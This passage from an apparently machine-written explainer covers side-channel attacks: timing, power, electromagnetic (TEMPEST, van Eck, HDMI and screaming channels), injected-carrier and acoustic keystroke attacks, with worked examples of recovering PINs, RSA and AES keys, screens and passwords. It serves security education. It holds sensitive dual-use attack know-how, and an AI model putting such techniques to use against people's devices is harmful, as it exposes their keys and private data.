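# Side-channel attacks: recovering secrets from radio emissions, sound, power, timing and speculative execution

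## What is a side channel?

A side channel is an unintended path by which a system reveals information through physical effects or timing. Computers, phones, bank cards and cipher machines draw power, give off radio waves and faint sounds, and take time to process data. When one of these effects varies with the data inside the machine, anyone who measures it can learn something about the data. A side-channel attack uses such measurements to recover a secret, most often a cryptographic key, which is a number that lets its holder read encrypted messages or sign messages in someone else's name.

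Engineers first encountered side channels in cipher machines around the Second World War. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Side Channels* (2020), three or four kinds of side-channel attack have caused losses in the billions of dollars. NATO governments spent billions a year on shielding against stray radio signals. Banks delayed adopting smartcards for two or three years in the late 1990s, after researchers showed that a card's power use revealed its keys. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of January 2018 exploited a standard technique for speeding up processors to leak data.

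What counts as unintended depends on the interface, the agreed way of using a system. In *Hints for Computer System Design*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1983) describes an interface between two programs as the set of assumptions each programmer must make about the other program to show that their own is correct. He adds that users also rely on a program running in a reasonable amount of time, but usually nobody writes down what "reasonable" means, so a program can meet its specification and still take a slightly different time for every secret it handles. The US standards institute NIST draws the same boundary in its glossary entry for *side channel*, which covers inferences from a program's "non-functional characteristics", such as running time, and from coincidental effects of the hardware, such as changes in power use.

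### Side channels and covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a related problem. A customer wants to run someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

Blocking the obvious routes, such as writing a file or sending a message, does not stop the program from leaking data. It might encode a few bits in the bill it issues. It might use file locks, opening a file or leaving it closed so that an accomplice elsewhere on the machine learns one bit by trying to open the same file. Or it might alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that the accomplice sees the machine speed up and slow down. This last signal is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will get information through reliably however small the effect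 is, provided it is not zero.

He kept the name "covert channels" for routes like the last one, "not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers also applied the term to tricks with files and locks, and they now distinguish covert channels from side channels by purpose. In Anderson's wording, a side channel leaks by accident and a covert channel leaks deliberately. When Anderson was learning to program on an IBM 1401 at school in 1972, a radio tuned to the machine's clock frequency gave out a whistle, which was a side channel because it changed with the data being processed. A schoolmate then wrote subroutines of different lengths to make the computer play a tune on the radio, and one could build a covert channel the same way.

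A covert channel needs a cooperating sender inside the system, so a customer with good reason to trust the program need not fear one. That trust doesn't protect against side channels, because correct programs with no malicious code leak too. Side channels are harder to read in one respect, because the attacker has to work with whatever the machine happens to leak, whereas a covert sender can repeat its message and choose a convenient encoding.

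Even a very slow leak can reveal a secret key. Anderson writes that designers of military systems used to regard one bit per second as a good upper limit for a covert channel. At that rate, stealing satellite photographs would take a long time, but a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes.

Lampson proposed letting the customer dictate everything the program feeds into each channel. The operating system would enforce this by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads. If the overhead was too high, the customer could instead accept a limit on the rate of leakage. Both approaches require a list of the channels, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

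### Why computation leaves traces

A chip consists of transistors, microscopic switches that turn on and off as it calculates. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that when a transistor switches, charge moves onto or off its gate and electrons flow, which consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation. How many transistors switch depends on the numbers passing through the circuit. In the paper's example, adding the hexadecimal (base-16) bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00. The current the chip draws therefore varies slightly with the data it processes.

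IEEE's overview *Side-channel Attacks* explains that the same imprint appears in the field the chip radiates. A probe held close to the chip can pick it up from one block of circuitry at a time. Changing currents also exert small forces on parts such as coils and capacitors, which vibrate and make sound. According to Tampere University's course page *Side-channel and fault attacks (advanced)*, the governments' protective standards, known as TEMPEST, cover vibration and sound as well as radio.

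Running time leaks information because different data cause different amounts of work. Paul Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), lists the usual causes: shortcuts past unnecessary operations, branches in the program, instructions that take longer for some numbers than for others, and the state of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The cipher IDEA, for example, multiplies numbers in a way that treats zero as an exception, and some versions of the software skip the multiplication when one of the numbers is zero. Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues (1998), in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, confirmed the timing difference on an early version of the email encryption program PGP and worked out how to use those zeros to recover the key.

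Two programs on one processor also commonly share a cache, so each one changes which data the other can fetch quickly. By timing its own memory accesses, a program can learn something about what the other has been doing. IEEE notes that this works between separate virtual machines in a cloud data centre, where the two programs may belong to different companies. The attacker needs permission to run code on the same computer, but no antenna or probe.

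### Guessing a secret piece by piece

These imprints are small, but together they can reveal a whole key, as the example of a simple lock shows.

Suppose a door lock has a four-digit PIN. Its program compares the typed digits with the stored ones from left to right and stops at the first mismatch. Stopping early is ordinary good programming, since one wrong digit is enough to reject the PIN. But if each comparison takes a millisecond, the lock takes one millisecond to reject a PIN whose first digit is wrong, and two milliseconds to reject one whose first digit is right but whose second is wrong.

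An attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" must try whole PINs, 10,000 of them in the worst case. With a good enough timer, the attacker can instead find one digit at a time, starting with 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on up to 9000. The guess that takes longest has the right first digit. Ten more guesses find the second digit and ten more the third. The last digit takes at most ten, because the lock opens when it is right. The worst case is now 4 × 10 = 40 guesses.

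For a secret of n symbols with k possible values each, the work falls from kⁿ guesses to k × n. Adding symbols then doesn't help much. A fifth digit multiplies the first attacker's work by ten but adds only ten guesses to the second attacker's. The figure of 40 guesses assumes a perfect timer. Real timings are noisy, so an attacker might have to repeat each guess many times and average the results. A lock that always compared all four digits before answering would close this channel.

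Something very similar happened on Tenex, an operating system of the 1970s. Lampson describes how its password check compared one character at a time and waited three seconds after a wrong password to discourage guessing. A memory error, rather than a delay, revealed whether a character was right. A user could place the guess in memory so that its first character was the last thing on one page and the next page did not exist. If the first character was wrong, the check stopped and reported a bad password. If it was right, the check tried to read the second character, and the system reported the missing page instead. Each character could take 128 values, so finding a password of n characters took about 64n tries on average instead of 128ⁿ/2. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of 36 quadrillion. With the three-second delays, 512 tries took about 25 minutes.

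Power use can also be a side channel. Anderson reproduces measurements that Markus Kuhn and Sergei Skorobogatov made on a car immobiliser's microcontroller, which holds a service password. They tried all 256 values of the password's first byte and recorded the current each time. A recording of one run is called a trace, and the trace for the correct byte looked different from the other 255.

### RSA and AES

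Cryptographic keys are far too long to guess whole, but ciphers process them in pieces, as the lock does with its PIN. Most of the important attacks target one of two ciphers.

RSA takes its name from Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who published it in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978). Each user picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a public exponent e. The user keeps a private exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone can encrypt a message M, written as a number, by computing

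C = Mᵉ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Only the holder of d can undo this, by computing Cᵈ mod n. Signing a message also uses d. The public n hides p and q because factoring large numbers is hard, and whoever learns either prime can work out d.

Since d is enormous, no computer multiplies C by itself d times. It goes through the binary digits of d from left to right, starting from 1. At every digit it squares the running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by C. Take d = 13, which is 1101 in binary:

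| Bit of d | Operations | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | square, multiply | C |
| 1 | square, multiply | C³ |
| 0 | square | C⁶ |
| 1 | square, multiply | C¹³ |

The sequence of operations reveals the key. Anyone who could tell a squaring from a multiplication by its sound, current or timing could read off 1101 without factoring anything.

AES works differently: sender and receiver share one secret key. The version called AES-128 has a 16-byte key, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes and runs through ten rounds of scrambling, as NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies. It begins by combining each byte of data with one byte of the key by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Each result then goes through the S-box, a fixed and public table that replaces every possible byte with another; hexadecimal 53, for instance, becomes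 ED. In symbols, with X for a data byte, K for a key byte, S for the table and ⊕ for exclusive-or, the value after these two steps is

I = S[X ⊕ K].

The rest of the round shuffles and mixes the bytes, so later values depend on many key bytes at once. But at this early point, each value depends on a single key byte, which has only 256 possible values. Kocher and colleagues point out that an attacker with any efficient test for whether a guess at one key byte is right can therefore find all 16 separately. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests, while trying whole keys could take up to 2¹²⁸, a number with 39 digits. Much side-channel research consists of finding efficient tests of this kind.

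### Why a strong cipher can still fail

Kelsey and colleagues distinguish between a cipher as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs and a concrete implementation of it. Traditional codebreaking attacks the function, so its results apply to every implementation, but they are often of little practical use. They calculate that an attack needing 2⁴⁰ known messages requires almost nine terabytes of data encrypted under one key, which a system could easily refuse to supply. A side-channel attack works only against implementations that leak information, but it can take far less effort.

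Ciphers built in rounds are especially exposed to side channels. Each round is weak by itself, and Kelsey and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows much about what goes into one round can quickly recover that round's key. The cipher's strength comes from stacking rounds so that the values passed between them stay hidden, and a side channel tends to reveal those values.

Security arguments leave out side channels because, according to Kocher and colleagues, designers have traditionally assumed that the environment exposes nothing "beyond the specified inputs and outputs". A proof based on that assumption can be correct and still not apply to a physical chip. Researchers proved SSL/TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, secure in the late 1990s, but Anderson counts about one attack a year on its implementations since then, mostly through side channels. In *Physically Observable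 Cryptography*, Micali and Reyzin (2004) thought the problem serious enough to threaten the relevance of the whole mathematical approach, so they proposed a mathematical model in which the adversary sees physical measurements as well as messages.

### Passive and active attacks

In a passive attack, the attacker only measures the device. It runs normally, and its owner sees no sign that anything is wrong. Typing guesses into a lock and timing its responses is still passive, because the attacker uses the keypad as anyone would. A profiled attack, in which the attacker first studies a copy of the device to learn how it leaks, is also passive.

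An active attack disturbs the device. MITRE's entry *Side-Channel Attack*, in a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, covers both passive and active attacks, and gives voltage glitches, clock glitches and laser pulses as examples of active ones. Anderson describes how one faulty signature can break an RSA key. To save time, a smartcard often computes a signature in two halves, one using p and the other using q, and then combines them. Suppose a glitch spoils only the q half. Raising the faulty signature to the public exponent e and subtracting the value the card was supposed to sign then gives a number that p divides and q does not. The greatest common divisor of that number and the public n is p, which breaks the key. Not everyone would call this a side channel, because the secret comes out through the card's normal output, after a fault in the computation.

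Some attacks both observe a device and disturb it. Anderson reports that Skorobogatov shone a laser on a single transistor during half of his power measurements, which let him read one chosen bit. Power measurements alone often give only the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in a value. The difference between observing and disturbing still matters for designing defences, because a card can detect a faulty RSA signature by checking it with the public exponent before releasing it, but has no comparable way to detect that someone is measuring its current.

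## How do radio emissions give away what a machine is processing?

Whenever a current inside a machine switches on or off, the wire carrying it sends out a brief pulse of radio energy. The pattern of pulses depends on the data being processed, so someone with a good enough receiver can sometimes recover that data. Engineers call such a signal a compromising emanation. Governments studied the problem in secret for about forty years before it became widely known. The main account of the early period is *TEMPEST*, a classified history that the US National Security Agency (NSA) produced in 1972 and later released in part.

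### The 131-B2 mixer

In the Second World War, the US Army and Navy protected their teletypewriter messages with one-time tapes. Each tape carried as many random characters as the message had, and nobody was supposed to use it twice. Codebreakers can't recover such a message from the ciphertext alone, however much computing power they have. Bell Telephone had sold the military the machine that combined message and tape, the 131-B2 mixer, with an assurance that it was secure. In 1943, a researcher testing one at a Bell laboratory noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab each time the machine stepped. Examining the spikes more carefully, he found he could read the message from them.

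A teletypewriter represents each character as five on-or-off signals. Relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, handled these signals one after another. Each relay abruptly changed a current as it operated, so a character produced five small spikes. The tape hid the message on the line, but the mixer had to handle the plain message to encipher it, and the spikes followed the plain message.

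Bell reported this to the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. Its officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field and would not halt wartime cipher operations without proof. Bell's engineers therefore set up in New York, on Varick Street, opposite a Signal Corps cipher centre some 80 feet away. They recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the plaintext, a speed that analysts have rarely equalled since, according to the NSA's history.

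### Shielding, filters and the 200-foot zone

The Signal Corps then asked Bell for a remedy. Within about six months, Bell suggested shielding the machine to hold in its radio waves and magnetic fields, filtering its power and signal lines, or using cover signals, which are extra emissions meant to drown out the leak. (The history calls this last method "masking", a word that cryptographers now use for something else.)

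Bell built a modified mixer with shielding and filters, but had to seal the machine almost completely, which trapped heat and made parts hard for operators and repairers to reach. The Army also couldn't make the changes in the field, so every mixer would have had to go back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps rejected the modified mixer and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. This was a strange choice, because a listener at the edge of such a zone is only about 50 feet from its centre, and Bell's engineers had read messages from 80 feet away.

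After the war, most of the people involved returned to civilian life, the Army dispersed and destroyed the files, and the cipher agencies apparently forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when staff experimenting with the same mixer read plaintext about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New filters worked fairly well against signals on the wires but did nothing about the radio waves. The NSA's predecessor therefore ordered stations to control the area within 200 feet, to run at least ten teletypewriters at once to provide cover signals, or, if they could do neither, to get a waiver.

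The history calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". Nobody had evidence that interception became impractical beyond that distance. Officials chose it as the largest zone most stations could reasonably maintain, and they believed reading signals from that far away would be extremely difficult with the instruments of the time.

Engineers also began testing other cipher machines, and every one radiated. In machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line changed with the number of rotors moving. By 1955 engineers had modified some teletypewriter equipment so that all its relays operated at once, which merged the five spikes into one. This failed because the size of the spike still changed from character to character, and analysts could read it quickly.

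Suppose that after such a change, the size of the spike reveals only how many of the five signals are on, which is the character's Hamming weight. The 32 possible characters then fall into six groups, of 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. If all characters are equally likely, each spike still supplies about 2.2 of the 5 bits that identify a character, and an analyst who knows the language can often fill in the rest from context. Engineers also tried a balanced ten-wire system that would make every character's signal look identical, but they couldn't keep it balanced in practice.

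Most evidence that anyone was intercepting these emissions was circumstantial. In 1962, a US officer in Japan was inspecting the 200-foot zone around a small cipher centre when he noticed an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital building, perhaps 100 feet away. The antenna was gone by the next day. The Soviet Union had also published interference standards in 1954 that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, even though teletypewriters produced less interference.

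### The French embassy cipher

The best-known account of a successful attack is in *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, a former scientist at the British security service MI5. *Soft Tempest* (Kuhn and Anderson, 1998) summarises his account. In 1960, during Britain's talks on joining the European Economic Community, the prime minister feared a veto from the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and wanted to know France's position. The intelligence services couldn't break the French diplomats' cipher, but Wright and his assistant, Tony Sale, noticed a faint second signal in the enciphered traffic. They built equipment to recover it and found that it was the plaintext.

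In *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006), Kuhn describes the second signal as weak high-frequency pulses on cables coming out of the embassy in London. This leak travelled along a wire, like the one the CIA had found in 1951. The story depends on one participant's memoir, but Kuhn includes it among the few published cases in which an attacker benefited in practice from compromising emanations. His other example is from the First World War, when armies used single-wire field telephones whose current returned through the ground. The enemy could push rods into the earth, amplify the voltage between them and listen to the conversation.

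### Rebuilding a screen from radio noise

The public learned about the problem in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed that a modified television set could reconstruct the contents of a computer screen from a distance. He published a paper and gave a five-minute demonstration on the BBC. Some later authors call his paper the first unclassified one on the subject, though Kuhn and Anderson mention a Swedish report from 1983.

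The monitors of the time used cathode-ray tubes, in which an electron beam draws the picture one line at a time. They amplified the incoming video signal about a hundredfold to control the beam, and so they radiated a signal quite similar to a television broadcast. An ordinary television couldn't show the picture, because the stray signal lacked usable synchronisation pulses, which mark where each line and each frame begins. Van Eck replaced the television's pulse generators with oscillators he could adjust by hand until the picture stood still.

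The same principle applies to a modern screen, and the timing is easy to work out. A 1080p screen shows 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, usually 60 times a second. The video signal also contains blank periods at the ends of lines and frames, which originally gave the electron beam time to fly back. Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, give the full frame as 2,200 × 1,125 pixel periods, blanks included. Therefore:

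2,200 × 1,125 × 60 = 148,500,000 pixel periods per second (148.5 MHz)

1,125 × 60 = 67,500 lines per second

Each line of the video signal lasts about 14.8 millionths of a second. The eavesdropper cuts a long recording of signal strength into strips of exactly that length and stacks them from top to bottom. The vertical stroke of a letter disturbs the signal at the same point in several neighbouring lines, so the disturbances line up in the stack and the stroke reappears. After 1,125 strips the next frame begins, and the eavesdropper lays it over the previous one.

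Reconstructing a screen's image from its radio emissions requires very precise timing. An error of one part in a million shifts the picture by about 148 pixels every second, and Kuhn puts the accuracy needed for a stable image at seven or eight decimal digits. Video standards narrow the eavesdropper's search because they permit few combinations of resolution and timing. Fernández and colleagues count only 64 for version 1.4 of HDMI, the common digital video cable.

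Screens repeat nearly the same picture 60 or more times a second, so a program can average many frames to reduce random noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of frames, so averaging 12 frames cuts it by a factor of about 3.5. The need for precise timing also helps the eavesdropper separate one computer from its neighbours. Even identical computers run at very slightly different speeds, so once the eavesdropper has matched the timing of one, the other's picture slides across the frame and averages out to a grey blur.

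An image reconstructed from a cathode-ray monitor's emissions shows only the edges of what was on the screen, because the receiver picks up a pulse wherever the beam switches between light and dark along a line. Plain black and plain white areas look alike. Text stays readable because vertical edges carry most of the information in letters and readers can recognise a letter from part of its outline. Photographs have softer edges, so they are much harder to make out.

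### Flat panels and digital cables

Kuhn found that some flat panels were considerably easier to read by radio than many cathode-ray monitors, even though flat panels have no electron beam. The signal comes from the cable that carries the picture to the panel, and in a laptop this cable runs through the hinge. He read text from a Toshiba laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, in an office building with well over a hundred other computers. He needed no directional antenna and averaged only 12 frames. The cable sends each colour as its own pattern of bits, so his image showed not only edges but also different colours as different shades.

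HDMI should leak very little in theory. It sends each stream of bits down a pair of wires, with one wire carrying the mirror image of the other, so the fields around them ought to cancel. If s(t) is the signal and V a constant voltage, the wires carry V + s(t) and V − s(t), which add up to 2V whatever the picture. In a real cable the two halves never match exactly. If one of them arrives late by a tiny delay δ, the sum becomes

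2V + s(t) − s(t − δ),

which changes briefly every time a bit flips. The cable radiates this remainder.

HDMI also turns every 8-bit colour value into a 10-bit code, so at 1080p the cable carries almost 1.5 billion bits a second for each colour. Fernández and colleagues' radio receiver could take at most 50 million samples a second, so each sample blended about 30 bits. Because they couldn't recover the bits from these samples, they trained a neural network to estimate the most plausible picture behind the blended signal. They trained it on 1,302 real captures and a larger set of simulated ones, both made from typical screen contents such as web pages and scientific articles.

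They then ran text-recognition software on the recovered and original images and counted the characters that differed:

| Method, tested on real captures | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier software without the network | 92.2% |
| Network trained only on simulated signals | 49–55% |
| Network trained only on real captures | 35.3% |
| Network trained on simulated signals, then real captures | 29.8% |

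Fernández and colleagues point out that a human reader can fill in most of the missing text even at an error rate of 30%. Simulation also made the attack easier to prepare, because a network first trained on simulated signals needed only a tenth of the real captures to reach an error rate of 35.0%.

These figures don't show how far away the attack works, because the researchers put the antenna fairly close to the cable. They took it as settled that the leak exists and wanted to improve the processing. They also trained the network on only one screen resolution, and half the characters came out wrong when they tried an image at another. Greek letters and mathematical symbols came out badly too, because the training images contained few of them. The network made up for much of the missing signal by using patterns it had learned from typical screens, but this helped less with unusual content.

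Work since then has applied similar methods to particular targets, including voting machines. In the Netherlands, a group opposed to electronic voting had already shown in 2006 that it could eavesdrop from several tens of metres on the machine that collected 90% of the country's ballots, according to *Side Channels*. *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (2026) describes an experiment on a replica of Brazil's ballot screen. The machine's published specifications give a resolution of 1,280 × 720, which means 1,650 × 750 pixel periods including blanking intervals, and a pixel clock of 74.25 MHz. The researchers recovered the ballot from another room through a masonry wall, although a replica may not leak exactly as the real machine does. *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter--Ballot Linking* (2026) extends the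 idea to matching ballots with the voters who cast them.

Researchers have also studied emissions from keyboards and phones. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) concerns keystrokes that leak from keyboards with repaired cables. Kong (2026), in *Chinese researchers find a peephole to any smartphone*, reports a technique, tested on an iPhone 15 Pro, that identifies which app is in use from a phone's faint emissions. Identifying an app requires much less information than reading the screen.

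### Beaming a signal in

An eavesdropper who only listens can pick up only what the device happens to radiate. *Reflecthernet* (2026) notes that such signals are typically weak and noisy and depend on the target's shielding. In 1998, Kuhn and Anderson described how an attacker could instead beam radio waves at a keyboard cable and detect keypresses from changes in the signal that came back. One reader of an early draft told them he had extracted data from equipment certified under the US TEMPEST standards by aiming a microwave beam at it. They suggested that such vulnerabilities might explain why the Soviet Union used to flood Western diplomatic buildings with microwaves.

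Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, developed this approach into InjectEave, an attack that can recover the sound playing in headphones. Sound is hard to eavesdrop on passively because its electrical signal varies at most about 20,000 times a second, while the wires inside a device radiate efficiently only at millions of cycles a second or more.

InjectEave beams in a steady radio wave, called a carrier, at a frequency that the device's wiring picks up well. Inside the device, the carrier meets the audio signal in an amplifier. A perfect amplifier would simply enlarge both, but real ones are slightly nonlinear, so the output also contains a small amount of the square of the input. If A is the audio signal and C the carrier, then

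(A + C)² = A² + C² + 2AC.

The last term is the carrier with its strength rising and falling in time with the sound, as in AM radio. The device's wiring radiates this mixture, and the attacker demodulates it. Earlier active attacks measured how a device reflected a beam as its circuits changed state, which is enough to recover ones and zeros. InjectEave can recover a continuous sound wave because the device itself mixes the sound with the carrier.

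Yan and colleagues tested this explanation on individual components. Without the carrier, they found no trace of the secret signal between 0 and 2 GHz. When they replaced the nonlinear components with plain resistors, the leak disappeared even with the carrier on.

They then tested 11 household devices, including headphones, an office phone, fans and lamps. At the normal transmitting power, the maximum distance ranged from 1 metre for Apple earbuds on an iPhone to 6 metres for two models of wireless headphones and a fan. For the audio devices, these figures are for detecting a steady test tone in at least 5 of 30 attempts, which is much easier than following speech. In a separate test at 5 metres, the success rate for recovering words from one of the wireless headphone models had fallen to 4.4%.

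The researchers reached the widely reported distance of 30 metres only by adding an amplifier, which raised the power from about 63 milliwatts to 10 watts. They describe recovering "audible speech information" at that distance but give no word error rate. In a more modest test that was closer to a real attack, they recovered intelligible speech from a headset during a simulated video call, through a 30-centimetre concrete wall and from just over a metre away.

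The attacker also has to know the device's model and test a similar device to find out which frequencies work, so this is a profiled attack. That isn't a large obstacle, since a frequency found on one pair of headphones worked equally well on two others of the same model. Microphones were much safer than headphones. The researchers could eavesdrop on them only from about 30 centimetres, because a microphone's signal is at least a hundred times weaker.

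Amir (2026) explains in *Researchers can make headphones leak audio through a wall* that encryption doesn't help because the audio leaks after the device has decoded it. Twisting the two wires of an audio cable around each other cut the leak from a USB speaker by 10.7 decibels, or about a factor of 12 in power.

### Screaming channels

Many wireless devices have a processor and a radio transmitter on the same piece of silicon, which makes them smaller and cheaper. The processor's switching creates electrical noise, some of which travels through the silicon into the transmitter. The transmitter amplifies this noise and broadcasts it along with the Bluetooth or Wi-Fi signal. Without this amplification, an attacker usually has to hold a probe within millimetres of a low-power chip to read its emissions. Camurati, Poeplau and colleagues (2018) discovered the leak, which takes its name from their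 paper, *Screaming Channels*.

Researchers recovered a full AES-128 key from a common Bluetooth chip at a distance of 10 metres. The attack did not use the content of the Bluetooth messages, which only interfered with it, but the transmitter had to be on while the chip was encrypting. The experiment took place in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections and blocks interference, so it did not show whether the attack would work in an ordinary building.

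In *Understanding Screaming Channels*, Camurati, Francillon and Standaert (2020) profiled one device over a cable, and five months later used that profile to attack a different device of the same type from 15 metres away in an office. The attack used 5,000 traces, each averaged over 1,000 repetitions of the same encryption, so the target had to encrypt about five million times. The measurements only narrowed down the key, so the attackers had to search up to 2²³ (about 8 million) candidates to find it, which is trivial for a computer. They could still extract traces of individual encryptions at 60 metres.

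The repetitions are probably the hardest condition to meet outside a laboratory. *Virtual Triggering* (2022) explains that the signal is very noisy and has gaps whenever the radio stops transmitting, so researchers force the device to encrypt the same data with the same key many times and average the recorded signals. An attacker can't always make a device do this, although Camurati and colleagues demonstrated a proof-of-concept attack on the authentication method of Google's Eddystone Bluetooth beacons.

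More recent work tries to extract more information from each transmission. *Multi-Screaming-Channel Attacks* (2025) treats the leaks at different radio frequencies as separate side channels and combines them. Laskov's *Screaming channel attacks from 2018 to today* (October 2026) highlights a survey by researchers in China that collects the attacks published since the original discovery, under the broader name of far-field electromagnetic side-channel attacks.

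The 2018 and 2020 attacks recovered keys from AES running as software on the chip's general-purpose processor. The chip also has a dedicated circuit for AES, but Camurati and colleagues couldn't detect its internal operations in the radio signal. They detected a leak when the chip copied the key from memory into that circuit, but it was too faint for them to recover the key.

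## How can sound give away typing and cryptographic keys?

Eavesdroppers used sound against cipher machines long before anyone tried it on computers. Peter Wright's memoir, the source of the French embassy story, also describes an operation against the Egyptian embassy's Hagelin, a cipher machine whose key was the secret positions of its rotors. MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, listened through a telephone tap and counted the clicks as the operator set the rotors, as Genkin, Shamir and Tromer recount in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2014). The clicks revealed the rotor positions. Crypto Museum dates the operation, codenamed ENGULF, to 1956.

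After studying radio and power-line leaks, American engineers turned to sound. According to *TEMPEST*, they concluded that an eavesdropper usually needed a microphone in the same room as the machine. Even a piece of paper between a keyboard and the microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording, although shotgun microphones and large parabolic ones worked from hundreds of feet away with a clear path to the machine. An ordinary telephone could also pick up the sound if it was bugged or left off the hook. Lining the room with acoustic tiles made the problem worse, because the tiles absorbed echoes and gave a microphone inside the room a clearer signal. The engineers also found that ordinary microphones, probably planted to record conversations, could pick up machine sounds well enough to exploit. Such microphones had turned up in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

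### Why each key sounds different

Keyboard keys sound nearly identical to people, but in 2004 Asonov and Agrawal showed in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* that a neural network can tell them apart. A click lasts about a tenth of a second, with one peak as the key goes down and a weaker one as it comes up. Asonov and Agrawal used only the two or three milliseconds when the finger first touches the key, and measured how strong the sound was at each frequency.

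They trained the network on 100 recorded clicks from each of 30 keys, with every click labelled by key. On 300 new clicks from the same keyboard, the network's top-ranked key was correct 79% of the time, and the correct key was among its top three 88% of the time. In a simpler test with only two keys, a cheap parabolic microphone worked just as well from 15 metres away in a noisy hall.

They then investigated why the keys sound different. Removing the neighbouring keys did not affect the network's results. When they swapped the mechanisms of the K and L keys, the network identified K's mechanism as L and L's as K, so the sound depended on a key's position and not on small flaws in its parts. Finally, they used a milling machine to cut keys out of the keyboard, each on its own piece of the plastic plate, and the network could no longer tell them apart. The plate behaves like a drum, which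 sounds different depending on where someone strikes it.

This was a profiled attack, and the profile worked much less reliably when Asonov and Agrawal used the trained network on a second keyboard of the same type. Its first guess was right only 28% of the time, and the right key was among its first four guesses about half the time. An attacker would therefore want labelled recordings of the victim's own keyboard, which are hard to get. A hidden camera could supply the labels, but an attacker who can see the keys on camera doesn't need the sound.

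### Using English to label the sounds

Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar removed the need for labels in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited* (2005). They compared the problem to a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter. If each key had its own sound, identical on every press, a recording of someone typing English would be such a cipher, with sounds in place of letters. Codebreakers have long solved these ciphers by using the statistics of the language. But a real key's sound varies from one press to the next, so the attack has to work with probabilities.

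The attack begins by cutting the recording into keystrokes and sorting them by sound into 50 groups. The typist used only 30 keys, so some keys are spread over several groups. Some groups also contain more than one key.

Next, a program works out which keys the groups probably represent. Let q₁, q₂, … be the unknown keys and y₁, y₂, … the groups their sounds fell into. For any proposed sequence of keys, the program multiplies together, for every keystroke i,

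A(qᵢ₋₁, qᵢ) × η(qᵢ, yᵢ).

Here A is the probability that one letter follows another in English, which can be estimated by counting letter pairs in a large body of text, and η is the probability that a given key produces a sound in a given group. If a sound could be H or J and the previous key was T, A makes H the more likely choice, because "th" is far more common than "tj". The program starts with a rough guess of η, estimates the keys, uses those keys to improve η, and repeats. The researchers also marked several dozen presses of the space bar, which is easy to recognise by ear. This made the results more reliable but wasn't essential.

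The resulting text is full of errors, so the third step corrects it. For each garbled word, the program looks for dictionary words that could have produced it, given the letters the attack tends to confuse. It also takes into account which words commonly follow one another, so it can change "fur example" to "for example" even though "fur" is a real word.

The last step turns the corrected text into the labels that Asonov and Agrawal had needed from the start. The program picks out words in which the correction changed fewer than a quarter of the letters, since these are probably right, and uses them to train a new classifier that recognises keys by sound. Some of the labels are wrong, but most are right, and the classifier learns from many examples of each key. It then goes through the recording again and produces better text, which supplies better labels. Zhuang and colleagues ran three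 rounds of this. For a recording of about 12 minutes in a quiet room, the results were:

| Stage | Characters correct | Words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Groups labelled using letter statistics | 76.2% | 34.7% |
| Same text after spelling and grammar correction | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| Classifier after one round, by sound alone | 89.0% | 58.2% |
| Classifier after three rounds, by sound alone | 92.0% | 66.0% |
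| Same classifier with correction | 96.3% | 90.5% |

The 92.0% figure matters most for passwords, because by that stage the classifier recognises keys purely by their sound and so works on text that isn't English. The researchers tested it on random passwords made of letters. An attacker who tried the most likely candidates in order would find 90% of five-letter passwords, 77% of eight-letter ones and 69% of ten-letter ones within 20 attempts. With 75 attempts, the figure for ten-letter passwords rose to 80%, even though there are about 141 trillion possible passwords of ten lower-case letters.

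The attack's success depends heavily on the order of the candidates. If the classifier has a 92% chance of getting each letter right and its errors are independent, it gets all ten letters right only about 43% of the time. But it also gives a probability for every other key, and when it gets a letter wrong, the right one is often its second choice.

The test conditions were fairly favorable to the attack. One person typed everything in lower case and never used Shift. The program sometimes missed where a keystroke began, and the researchers fixed those mistakes by hand in three of the four main recordings. They did not correct the fourth, which was made in a noisy room, but still recovered 92.5% of its characters. The attack also recovered between 90% and 94% of the characters typed on three other keyboards, including two sold as "quiet".

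### From ten minutes of typing to one

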